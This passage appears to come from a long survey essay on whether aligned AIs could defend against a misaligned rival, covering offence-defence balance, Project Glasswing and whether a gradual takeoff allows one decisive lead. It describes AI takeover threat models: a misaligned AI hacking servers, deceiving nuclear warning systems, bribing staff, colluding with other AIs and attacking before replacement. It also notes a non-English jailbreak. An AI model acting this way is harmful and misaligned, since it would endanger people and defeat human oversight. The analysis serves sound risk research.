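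The defender also quoted an example of a safeguard that failed without any jump. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users could still get round the training by asking for forbidden things in Portuguese. Collier answered that developers had fixed most of the bad behaviour she knew of, or could have fixed it if they had wanted to. The example shows that gradual progress can still bring unpleasant surprises. But people found this one and survived it before anything worse happened, as believers in gradual progress expect.

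Collier's stronger objection was that the researcher had assumed the answer by defining a superintelligence as able to take over the world. She did not think every misaligned superintelligence would be able to, because success also depends on what others do. She argued that AIs might exceed human experts across a huge range of capability without any one of them being able to defeat humanity. Intelligence may not be enough for biological manufacturing, for example. The biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could do what the stories describe without many slow experiments in the real world. If she is right, the danger threshold is a good deal higher than Yudkowsky thinks, which leaves more room for useful AI below it.

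In a reply, someone who seems to be the essay's author agreed that the book does not show that extinction is certain, and hoped it would persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. Collier had said she would accept the claim that the chance of death is unacceptably high. They then disagreed mainly about whether near-certain extinction requires a sudden takeoff, and less about whether danger does.

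Others in the discussion asked whether there would be a critical try at all. One commenter expected AIs to take over more and more of the world's work and power without any single system being decisive, and compared this to genetic engineering. If each generation of engineered people were slightly more capable than the last, they might eventually hold most of the important positions, but nobody could point to the moment when someone built "the superhuman". In this view, developers could release imperfect AIs, watch them fail and correct the next ones.

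Another participant replied that the argument is about the first AI that people could not control if they had failed to align it, whether or not it is the first AGI. Someone who rejects the argument can claim that people will always be able to contain a failure and try again, or accept that there will be a critical try but claim that earlier AIs will have made people much better prepared for it. If people can contain every failure, no AI reaches the danger threshold, so the order of the thresholds doesn't matter to the rival-stopping argument. If they can't, the order matters, and the hope is that enough useful help comes first.

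A third participant thought people might lose the ability to change course long before any AI took over. The participant believed that little of the stock market's value had depended on AI investment five years earlier. By 2025, enough of it did that people in the same discussion cited this dependence as an argument against banning further development. Gradual progress gives people time to correct mistakes, but also time to become dependent on the technology they might need to stop.

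## Whether aligned systems can defend against a misaligned rival

If nobody gets a decisive lead, the case for stopping rival projects depends mostly on the premise that aligned AIs cannot contain a misaligned AI once it is running. Yudkowsky's own examples include no aligned AIs. A fairer test is a case where a careless developer builds an AI about as capable as the best aligned systems, months or a few years after they appear. The outcome would depend partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard attacking is compared with defending when both sides have similar means.

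### Byrnes's two claims

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects dangerous AGI to come from brain-like algorithms, claimed in a 2022 online discussion of Yudkowsky's views that there is no defence against an out-of-control AGI that wants to kill everyone, even with the help of an aligned AGI that is equally or more capable. He thought the only exceptions were aggressive acts far outside what people consider acceptable, such as preventing anyone from building the dangerous AGI. He also claimed that within years, not decades, of the first dangerous AGI, a great many actors would have enough computing power for one.

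Byrnes wanted people to debate these claims openly, because rejecting either one makes the future look less bleak. He could see why someone would worry much less than he did if they expected a very slow takeoff and thought an aligned AGI at DeepMind could protect everyone from a similar but misaligned one that Meta built the following year. Someone who thought dangerous AI would continue to need enormous amounts of computing power could hope that the few organisations involved would reach an agreement, perhaps after a near-disaster.

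Byrnes guessed that a single chip might already be fast enough to run a human-level AGI, and that only the right learning algorithm was missing. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, replied that an Nvidia A100 chip may match the brain in operations per second but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, probably orders of magnitude less per operation than the brain, so developers would have to link many chips together.

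The claim about computing power could still be true. Suppose the first dangerous system costs $10 billion to train, and better algorithms cut that cost to a third each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. The same system would cost about $1.1 billion after two years and $41 million after five. Thousands of companies could then afford to become rivals, but their AI would be five years behind the best.

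### Why an equally capable aligned AI might fail

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful aligned AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. One reason is that attack may be easier than defence. His most extreme example is "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they overrun the environment. He assumed that once somebody had released them, the only defence would be to spread other tiny machines everywhere. He doubted that people would agree to this even if a trustworthy AGI told them they had no better option. He also said he had no expertise in nanotechnology, and nobody knows whether such machines are possible.

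Another reason is that defenders have to obey the law. Barten's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) discusses this in more detail. An AI that does what its owner intends acts for a person or organisation that is liable for its actions. A misaligned AI can copy itself onto any server it manages to hack and pay people with stolen money. But the defender may have legal access to money and staff, and the authorities may help it.

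Barten also points out that aligned AI adds little to the power to prevent dangerous projects. Governments can already shut such a project down if they have political support, and a law-abiding AI would not do so without that support because it would be illegal. An aligned AI can, however, make a takeover harder once the misaligned AI is running. A developer that wants its aligned AI to stay within the law therefore has to hope that this defence works.

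People may also refuse to give an AI the access it needs. Byrnes imagined DeepMind asking an aligned AGI what to do next, and the AGI answering that it should improve itself, think of all the ways to destroy the world, and then work out how to defend against them. He thought a company careful enough to have survived that long would find this far too dangerous. In his scenario, the company goes back to using its AI for cancer research, and a few months later Meta's AI kills everyone. Another participant replied that a company committed enough to align an AGI would understand why it had to use it. Both reactions seem possible, and a company might change its mind if it saw the rival coming.

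Finally, people need many defences at once. A commenter under *Continuity Assumptions* listed the threats of nanotechnology, nuclear war, plagues, attacks on the power grid, ecological collapse, hijacked military hardware and information warfare. The commenter thought people could probably survive if any one defence failed, except the one against nanotechnology, but would be in big trouble if two or three failed.

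How bad this is depends on how reliable each defence is. If seven defences each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, all seven hold 48 per cent of the time, and at most one fails 85 per cent of the time. If each has only a 70 per cent chance, those figures fall to 8 and 33 per cent. The defenders' chances therefore depend heavily on whether a single success would be enough for the attacker.

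One participant in the 2022 discussion thought that neither a pandemic nor a nuclear war would kill everyone, and that very few methods could reliably kill even a tenth of humanity. Byrnes answered that an AI could combine methods, for example by using captured military drones against the survivors of a plague. The other participant thought there would be too many survivors, and that human soldiers would protect the food supply. In the end, Byrnes said he felt much less strongly that a pivotal act was definitely necessary than that people needed to work out the right answer.

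### Outgrowing rivals or helping them

Shulman thought a leading aligned AGI could protect the world without attacking anyone or entering another country's territory. It could use its lead to improve itself and develop radically better technology, then build factories in space that make more factories, growing so quickly that no follower could catch up. That would give it enough equipment to neutralise attacks on itself and to protect people from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and robots. He admitted that the Outer Space Treaty makes it questionable to claim resources in space, but thought the commercial use of asteroids was already a respectable idea. He also expected the AGI to be good at trading with other developers.

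Byrnes doubted that a real company would permit any of this. Another participant asked what would stop followers from using the resources the leader left behind as it expanded. Shulman answered that by the time growth slowed to the speed ships can travel, the followers would have missed their chance.

His plan shows that defence is possible in principle, but it depends on the first aligned AGI pulling so far ahead that nobody can threaten it, in effect using a decisive lead peacefully. It is much weaker evidence about a world where five developers stay close together, since each could start building in space at about the same time. People would also have to trust one AGI with overwhelming power, so its alignment would have to be about as good as Yudkowsky requires for an act that stops rivals.

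Another participant suggested that the first developer to align an AGI could give the design to everyone else. Most developers would have good reason to accept, because a safe, working design would save them a lot of effort. The AGI could also watch the internet and large computing centres for signs of new projects and report them to the authorities, who could require developers to use approved designs.

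Byrnes asked what would happen if the next developer thought its own design was better. He named Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Jeff Hawkins of Numenta as leaders who had heard the arguments about the danger and dismissed them for years. If each of twelve developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the gift, the chance that all of them accept is only 28 per cent. He also thought that some governments would ignore the warnings, and that proper monitoring would mean hacking into every data centre, including secret military ones.

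The other participant asked why every country had to cooperate to protect one, when aligned AIs could legally watch for new diseases and weapons at home and build defences there. This is a good question, because a proposal that lets only one or two misaligned AIs through leaves aligned AIs with a much easier job. Such a proposal fails completely only if a single misaligned AI is enough to doom everyone, which is the claim in dispute.

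### A misaligned AI with fewer resources

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, denies that claim. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, he compared a misaligned superintelligence to North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With those weapons 200 years ago, the country might have ruled the planet, but today it is poor and isolated. He concluded that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not on its absolute power.

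Barak treats intelligence roughly as an amount of computing power, which people can use to attack, to defend, or to make money. AI makes both attackers and defenders more effective, so defenders who start with far more resources should be able to keep order much as police and armies do now. He expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult, and he doubts that a lack of intelligence usually holds attackers back. He thinks better intelligence would have helped the defenders more than the attackers at Pearl Harbor, on 11 September 2001 and on 7 October 2023.

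A rival's strength depends on its computing power as well as its reasoning ability. A careless company's AI might reason as well as the best aligned AIs but run on far fewer chips. Suppose the world spends 5 per cent of its AI computing power on defence. If defenders need ten times as much computing power as attackers, they are safe as long as misaligned AIs control less than 0.5 per cent of the total. If they need a hundred times as much, the limit is 0.05 per cent. A misaligned AI that could steal computing power might pass either limit quickly, although defenders could move computing power from ordinary work to defence in an emergency.

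Barak told critics that he had in mind something like the United States against North Korea, not the United States against Russia. His argument is therefore strong when the rival is a small rogue AI, but weak when it is a misaligned AI that one of the largest companies has built and is using everywhere.

In the LessWrong comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a critic replied that a finite advantage for attackers can still be fatal. If an asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1825, some finite amount of intelligence and equipment could have deflected it, but nobody then had anything close to that amount. The critic added that every new dangerous technology is a separate risk, and that superintelligence could bring many such technologies within a few years. People have survived nuclear weapons so far, but with some very close calls.

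Barak answers that aligned AIs would usually discover each danger first, because they would outnumber misaligned ones, giving people time to prepare. He rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some level of technology devastates civilisation by default. He thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which showed during the COVID-19 pandemic that they could quickly impose harsh restrictions. A commenter replied that those restrictions worked only because the disease wasn't deadlier, and that they cost far more than creating such a pandemic would.

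Barten argues that some misaligned AIs might attack while they are still weak, because developers replace their models every few months and a misaligned model cannot always wait until it is sure to win. Toby Ord, another writer on existential risk, thinks such a model might have to rebel once it had even a small chance of winning. Early failed attacks would warn people and give them a chance to improve their defences. But a model that expects its successor to share its goals would have less reason to attack early.

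### The second-strongest AI

In the worst ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can build all those factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

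He thinks defenders don't need a clean victory, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack with a good chance of partly failing. But he sets three conditions. Local authorities who aren't puppets of the strongest AI must control physical security. The strongest AI must be unable to hack every defence at once, and unable to persuade people that they don't need defences. To protect people from such persuasion, he wants them to have AIs that are loyal to them personally, starting with politicians, officials and programmers.

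Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". On this view, the premise that there is no defence depends on a decisive lead. He would therefore rather spread AI capabilities widely than trust one leader, and he wants to make possible victims harder to hurt instead of tracking down every possible attacker. But the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* points out that if even one technology is both cheap and able to end the world, spreading AI for defence also gives that technology to attackers.

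Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the scenario's worst ending nobody ever learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so the second-strongest AI is misaligned too. Abram Demski added that all the defensive technology would then come from AIs in the same coalition, and that those AIs could fail to produce it or produce poor versions. Lukas Finnveden thought several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate against humanity and share what they won.

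Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own list, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. He also thought a misaligned AI might betray the others in exchange for a reward, since people can use laws and contracts to make their promises believable. Kokotajlo doubted that managers who trusted their AI would ever become suspicious enough, and Finnveden doubted that people would offer a large enough reward.

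These are serious objections to the hope that the future will go well, but most of them concern how many AIs are aligned. The rival-stopping argument assumes that somebody has aligned a very capable AI. The question is then whether that AI can protect people without stopping every rival. Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly AI and its company could block any particular attack, such as bioweapons, if they prepared carefully. He feared that the misaligned side would be too far ahead or would think of something else. He also noted that a secure power grid would not save France from robot armies made in America and China. Good defensive technology won't be enough if the attackers have most of the world's factories, which agrees with Barak's point about relative resources.

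Kokotajlo also thinks that hunting down attackers is sometimes the only practical choice. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Hunting down a misaligned AI doesn't require stopping all AI projects, just as police can catch murderers without banning knives. But someone must notice the misaligned AI early and be strong enough to shut it down.

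Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, objected that people rarely build defences in advance. Some people had developed psychosis while talking to chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk them out of it. He also noted that governments had not stopped risky virus research after COVID-19. These examples don't show that defenders are always late, but it is fair to ask for a case in which they were ready in time.

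### How the balance differs between fields

Barten estimates the present balance for several kinds of attack, and says that the estimates are speculative.

| Field | Present balance | How aligned AI could help | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Detect new diseases quickly and make countermeasures in many places | Whether detection can keep up with the making of new diseases |
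| Cyber security | Moderately favours attack | Prove that software is correct and repair flaws automatically | How much software people can check this way, and how fast they adopt the tools |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, may favour attack | Check claims and expose manipulation | Whether true claims tend to win |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Watch for threats, respond faster and strengthen buildings | How quickly governments buy and install the equipment |

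He also states what he calls the single domain theorem: if attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defence fails. This is true almost by definition, but people still have to find out which fields would be enough. A safe financial system would not compensate for an unstoppable plague. But breaking into many computers might not give an AI control of the world if people could switch to paper and radios while they rebuilt their systems.

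Some people expect new technology to change the balance less than these estimates suggest. Tabarrok's *The offense defense balance rarely changes* (2023) relies partly on evidence that the share of people killed in wars has stayed fairly steady over the centuries. A commenter objected that the share probably depends on how many deaths a country will accept before it gives up, rather than on how the fighting works. If so, it is poor evidence about the balance. The evidence also comes from wars between people who wanted to survive them, so it may not apply to a conflict with a misaligned AI.

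### Cyber security and the defenders' head start

In early April 2026, Anthropic tried giving defenders strong AI before attackers had it. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, so that they could search their own software while the model remained unavailable to the public. This put into practice Christiano's idea of using up free energy.

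Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update from May 2026 reported that defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws that the company rated high or critical in severity. The company said progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners had by October reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July.

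Repairs seem to have gone much more slowly. Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), examined Anthropic's own findings, which are counted separately from the partners' total. By November Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings, of which it had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September it had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026) reported the same result for a security magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

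The 217 fixes are about 0.6 per cent of all the findings and 3 per cent of the public ones. At the average rate of those seven months, fixing the remaining public findings would take about 19 years. This estimate illustrates the gap but is not a forecast, because the record may be incomplete. Developers can repair a flaw without telling Anthropic, and partners may have privately fixed many of the flaws they found in their own software.

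The totals may also overstate the number of dangerous flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports published about it. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells information about software flaws, but Anthropic also has an interest in its own programme looking successful.

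The security expert Bruce Schneier was already sceptical in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme a fantastic publicity move and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may have had comparable tools all along, which would make the defenders' head start shorter than it looked.

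Glasswing is still a partial answer to Yudkowsky's question about defences built in advance. It also shows that organisations will let an AI read important code when they fear that attackers will soon have a similar AI. In October Anthropic created three levels of access. The least restricted lets a small group test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic and the American government jointly check each member. But to fight off an attack, an AI might need full control of a live system, which is much more than permission to read code, and Byrnes could be right that people will refuse to give it that control.

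His worry about slow institutions fits the evidence better. AI made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to confirm the reports and change the software without breaking it. A misaligned AI that finds a flaw can use it at once. A head start of several months therefore helps only if defenders can complete repairs in that time, and so far they have completed few that outsiders can see.

Buterin expects software to favour the defender in the end, because developers could use AI to find every serious flaw before they release a program. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts. This is a reasonable hope for new software, but hospitals, factories and power companies will keep using old software for years. Both he and Byrnes could be right if defence wins in the long run but a misaligned AI arrives before then.

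### Biology

A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Buterin estimates that better air could cut this number by a factor of 4, quickly telling people they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, so a disease that would otherwise pass from each person to 12 others would pass to an average of 0.67 and die out.

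These figures are rough guesses, and the defences work less well against an attacker who knows about them. In the scenario, the disease spreads without anyone knowing they have it. If people never learn that they are infected, the defences cut transmission sixfold instead of 18-fold, each infected person infects two others, and the disease keeps spreading. Buterin's answer is constant genetic testing of the environment, which would detect unfamiliar viruses before anyone felt ill. His defence therefore depends especially on installing such testing almost everywhere before the attack.

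Inventing a cure quickly might not be enough either. Byrnes noted that scientists apparently created a working COVID-19 vaccine in a day, but that this didn't help much, because testing, manufacturing and politics took far longer. He was unsure whether AI could solve problems caused by officials avoiding blame or protecting their own interests.

Mirror bacteria are a harder case, and Buterin says his arguments don't cover them. They would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. In the discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a critic guessed that 50 experts bent on harm could in principle make them, given perhaps ten years and plenty of money, and that most of humanity would die. Another commenter expected making them to be too hard. Barak, who said he was not a biologist and knew little about mirror bacteria,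 thought that 5,000 experts on defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers. The critic doubted that even 5,000 could keep deaths below 30 per cent. People might survive on special antibiotics, but the bacteria would also kill most large plants.

The critic thought it might be pretty easy for American intelligence agencies to stop such a project if they tried. Prevention may therefore matter more than defence in biology, but it would target the weapon, and governments could control laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order without shutting down any AI project. Byrnes warned that this would need every capable laboratory to comply, and said he did not know how many there were. As laboratory work becomes cheaper and easier to do in secret, controlling it becomes more like controlling AI.

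### Nuclear command

Byrnes imagined a misaligned AI that starts a nuclear war without launching any missiles itself. It tricks early-warning systems, or bribes or threatens the people who run them, until nuclear powers believe they are under attack and destroy each other. The AI survives in a hacked data centre in New Zealand. To protect the warning systems, an aligned AI might need their source code or control of their computers, which he thought armed forces would refuse to give. It would also have to help every nuclear power. If the United States trusted such an AI but Russia did not, somebody could still bribe the staff of a radar station in Siberia.

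In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out the simplest failure, in which an AI with launch authority turns against its owners. But in Byrnes's scenario people remain in control and the AI deceives them, so the agreement does little to prevent it.

A person in control can also disobey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Barak wants AIs to follow clear instructions even when their own moral judgement disagrees, and he accepts that this would rule out an AI Petrov. His approach makes an AI easier to control, but somebody else then has to question a false alarm.

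Much of the protection in this field doesn't require a powerful AI. Governments can compare warnings from independent sensors, keep some of those sensors off shared networks, and give leaders more time to decide. These measures would help against deception by people as well as by AI, and they don't depend on an aligned AI being smarter than the attacker. But every nuclear power has to take them, because a misaligned AI can choose which one to deceive.

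## Whether a gradual takeoff can still give someone a decisive lead

Barak and Buterin both expect defence to work only if the attacker isn't far stronger than everyone else. People who expect gradual progress often assume this condition will hold. They think ideas will spread through sales, publications and theft, so that one project could get far ahead only by inventing more than the rest of the world combined.

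Kokotajlo (2019) rejected this reasoning in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

### How long a lead has to be

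Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about nine times in ten. At sea, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. No country conquered the world, because several stayed near the front and held one another back, but he concluded that a great power with a 30-year lead could have done it.

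If progress is ten times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 used to, and if it is a hundred times faster, less than four months are enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so Kokotajlo thought an AI project could plausibly get one.

He is not a historian, and the 30-year figure is rough. A commenter under the essay objected that the Germany of 1939 could not have fought for long in 1910, because nobody then produced enough fuel and steel for its army. The commenter also mentioned the American invasion of Afghanistan, which ended in political defeat even though the defenders' serious weapons came mostly from the war of the 1980s.

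Another commenter pointed out that the figure describes great powers, which are already a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, and it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of it. A lead that lets a great power win a war might therefore help a company much less.

The lead also has to last. In Kokotajlo's 2019 model, each project discovers innovations and chooses whether to publish them, and everyone can use the public ones. The leader is the project with the most private innovations, so it can stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world. Leaks and spying depend on people, so he did not expect them to speed up 10 to 100 times just because technological progress did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but he thought a single company could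 keep secrets much better than a whole economy.

Christiano answered that a company which keeps its technology to itself earns less, buys fewer computers and falls behind companies that sell theirs. Wei Dai suggested that a company could avoid this by selling a service while keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax a booming economy and spend the money on a secret project.

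He imagined a future in which the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The best one starts a year ahead, and spying and leaks cut its lead to six months. He compared those six months to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would correspond to only 5 to 50 years. For six months to match a 30-year lead, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast.

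### Why a lead shrinks when everyone speeds up

A few months after writing the essay, Kokotajlo found a larger mistake, which he said none of his critics had noticed. As he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks with the time the rival needs to catch up.

Suppose each project gains access to 100 new ideas a year, and the leader has 300 more than the next project. The leader is three years ahead, but a decisive advantage requires a 30-year lead. Then progress becomes ten times faster for everyone, so a three-year lead is enough. If the new ideas are public, the rival now gains 1,000 a year and can make up the gap of 300 in 0.3 years, so the leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo had assumed that the leader would remain three years ahead.

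If projects instead make all their progress in-house, the leader stays three years ahead, which is now enough to be decisive. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car reaches each point three seconds after the first. Similarly, the leader's ideas help it find more ideas, and the rival goes through the same acceleration three years later.

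Real projects use both their own ideas and public ones. Kokotajlo supposed that a leader gets 10 per cent of its ideas from its own work and 90 per cent from public research, which helps its rival equally. In his model, a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If a share s of the leader's progress comes from its own work, and its rival is an identical project running behind it, the leader's advantage in ideas grows by a factor of about 10ˢ by the time progress is ten times faster. The table applies this to a lead that begins at 300 ideas, or three years.

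| Share of progress made in-house | Lead in ideas after the speed-up | Lead in time | Is it the three years needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0.3 years | No |
| 10 per cent | about 380 | about 0.4 years | No |
| 50 per cent | about 950 | about 0.95 years | No |
| All | 3,000 | 3 years | Yes |

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. If the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. The leader might still attract more talent and money, gather more data from its users, or lobby for rules that slow its rivals, but these advantages would have to be very strong.

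He kept part of the conclusion. He thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gave no calculation for this, and the car model can't be used to make one, because it assumes identical companies and a company doing that much of the world's research would differ from its rivals.

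A rough calculation suggests that Kokotajlo's guess is plausible at the fast end of Christiano's forecast and looks wrong at the slow end. Suppose one company finds 30 per cent of all new ideas and keeps them secret, while its rivals share the other 70 per cent with one another and cannot hide them from the company. If the world's progress becomes a hundred times faster over three years, the rivals end up about 0.23 years behind, just short of the 0.3 years needed for a decisive lead. A 40 per cent share would be enough. But if progress becomes only ten times faster over those three years, a 30 per cent share puts the rivals about five months behind, and a decisive lead would require three years.

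### Compound growth and trade

A commenter on Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* made a related argument that doesn't rely on secrecy. AI might let a project increase its power and intelligence so quickly that others could not copy its innovations in time. Small differences in growth rate would then become gigantic differences in power.

Suppose one project doubles its capacity every four months and everyone else doubles theirs every five. After 40 months the project has grown 1,024-fold and the others 256-fold, so its capacity relative to theirs has quadrupled. If it began with 1 per cent of the world's AI capacity, it now has about 4 per cent, and at the same rates it would take about 11 years from the start to reach half. If both grew ten times faster, doubling every 12 and 15 days, it would reach half in about 13 months.

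Another commenter replied that a project can't easily keep growing faster than everyone else, because growth depends on trade. If both sides of a trade share the gains equally, a small company grows much faster than the world it trades with. A company worth 100 that gains 10 grows by 10 per cent, while a world worth 9,900 that gains 10 grows by about 0.1 per cent. Once the company is as big as the rest of the world, equal gains mean equal growth. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50 per cent a year for ten years, or nearly 58-fold, but it started with a tiny share of the car market. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong also grew quickly while they were catching up, then slowed to roughly the pace of other rich economies.

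A project that refused to trade might avoid this limit, but the commenter expected it to lose to projects that did trade, much as a car company that had to make everything itself could hardly sell any cars.

This reply is persuasive for today's economy, but it assumes that the gains are shared equally and that the leader needs things only others can make. A company with the only AI able to do a certain kind of research could charge a great deal for it. The limit also applies only once the company is a large part of the world economy, and by then the company might be very hard to resist.

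Christiano agreed that small differences in growth can compound into large differences in size, but he thought the argument needed many more steps to show that stopping rivals was necessary. He thought ordinary measures such as better corporate governance would deal with concentrated power if that were the whole problem. The commenter was making further claims about misalignment.

### States and companies

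In the exchange over Kokotajlo's essay, Christiano said that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and so would be something like a coalition of states. He found it believable that a major power could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and expected this to happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated. He objected to the idea that a company could do it.

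Kokotajlo replied in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism that AI had made much more effective, with some trickery, rather than by fighting it. He usually assumed that the company's own AIs had already taken over the company. If a company can take over a government this way, its size matters less than its access to a powerful state.

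The distinction matters for the Window premise because, if progress is gradual, a company acting alone is much less likely to be able to stop every rival than one working with the United States or China. These countries already have intelligence services, armies and control over a large part of the chip supply.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could become dominant without war. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so a country that is eight times as rich as another stays eight times as rich if both grow at the same rate. After AGI, countries could invest their output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and growth might keep speeding up. According to the study, however, most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

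If growth keeps speeding up, a constant lead in time becomes an enormous lead in size. A footnote to the study gives the example of two countries, one with 50 per cent more output than the other. At today's growth of 3 per cent a year, the smaller country is 14 years behind. If both follow the same path, it stays 14 years behind. But once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the larger country has 128 times the output of the smaller one.

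To model this, the study uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so real growth would have to level off before then.

Countries that trade with one another count as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the other three quarters kept trading with one another, they would grow three times as fast. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. According to Forethought's study, a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent to 8 between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would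 take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Cutting off trade would be costly, because no country can make every product that growth requires. The semiconductor industry, for example, depends on firms in many countries. But if output were doubling every year or faster, a leader might accept a temporary loss in exchange for lasting dominance.

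The study gives more weight to the spread of technology. A country that is behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques to build its R1 model. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing how performance rose when the model used more computing power to answer, already helped anyone who wanted to build something similar.

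AI companies would also have strong reasons to spread their technology, since most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI could make the most money by telling workers in German factories how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. The study concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. According to the study, this is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a small group might also do it after a coup.

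An appendix considers a single company that has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI, acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, and then has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months and could outgrow the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, the study's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. According to a later note in the appendix, the relevant doubling time is the one after a software explosion, when AI has rapidly improved itself, so faster doubling is more plausible than the study first assumed. The note still treats the company's success as unlikely.

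### How quickly rivals could copy

In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo argued about copying with Tom Davidson, who wrote it. Kokotajlo thought that people reverse-engineer new products at ordinary human speed, so if the leader's economy moved a hundred times faster, a rival would finish copying a product long after it had become obsolete. He also expected secrets to become easier to keep once AIs replaced human researchers, because fewer people could defect or be bribed.

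Davidson replied that rivals would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying with clues at least as much as inventing without them. They then realized they had been assuming different scenarios. Kokotajlo had assumed that only one country had superintelligence, while Davidson had pictured an American lead of about six months, with both American and Chinese AI in use across Europe.

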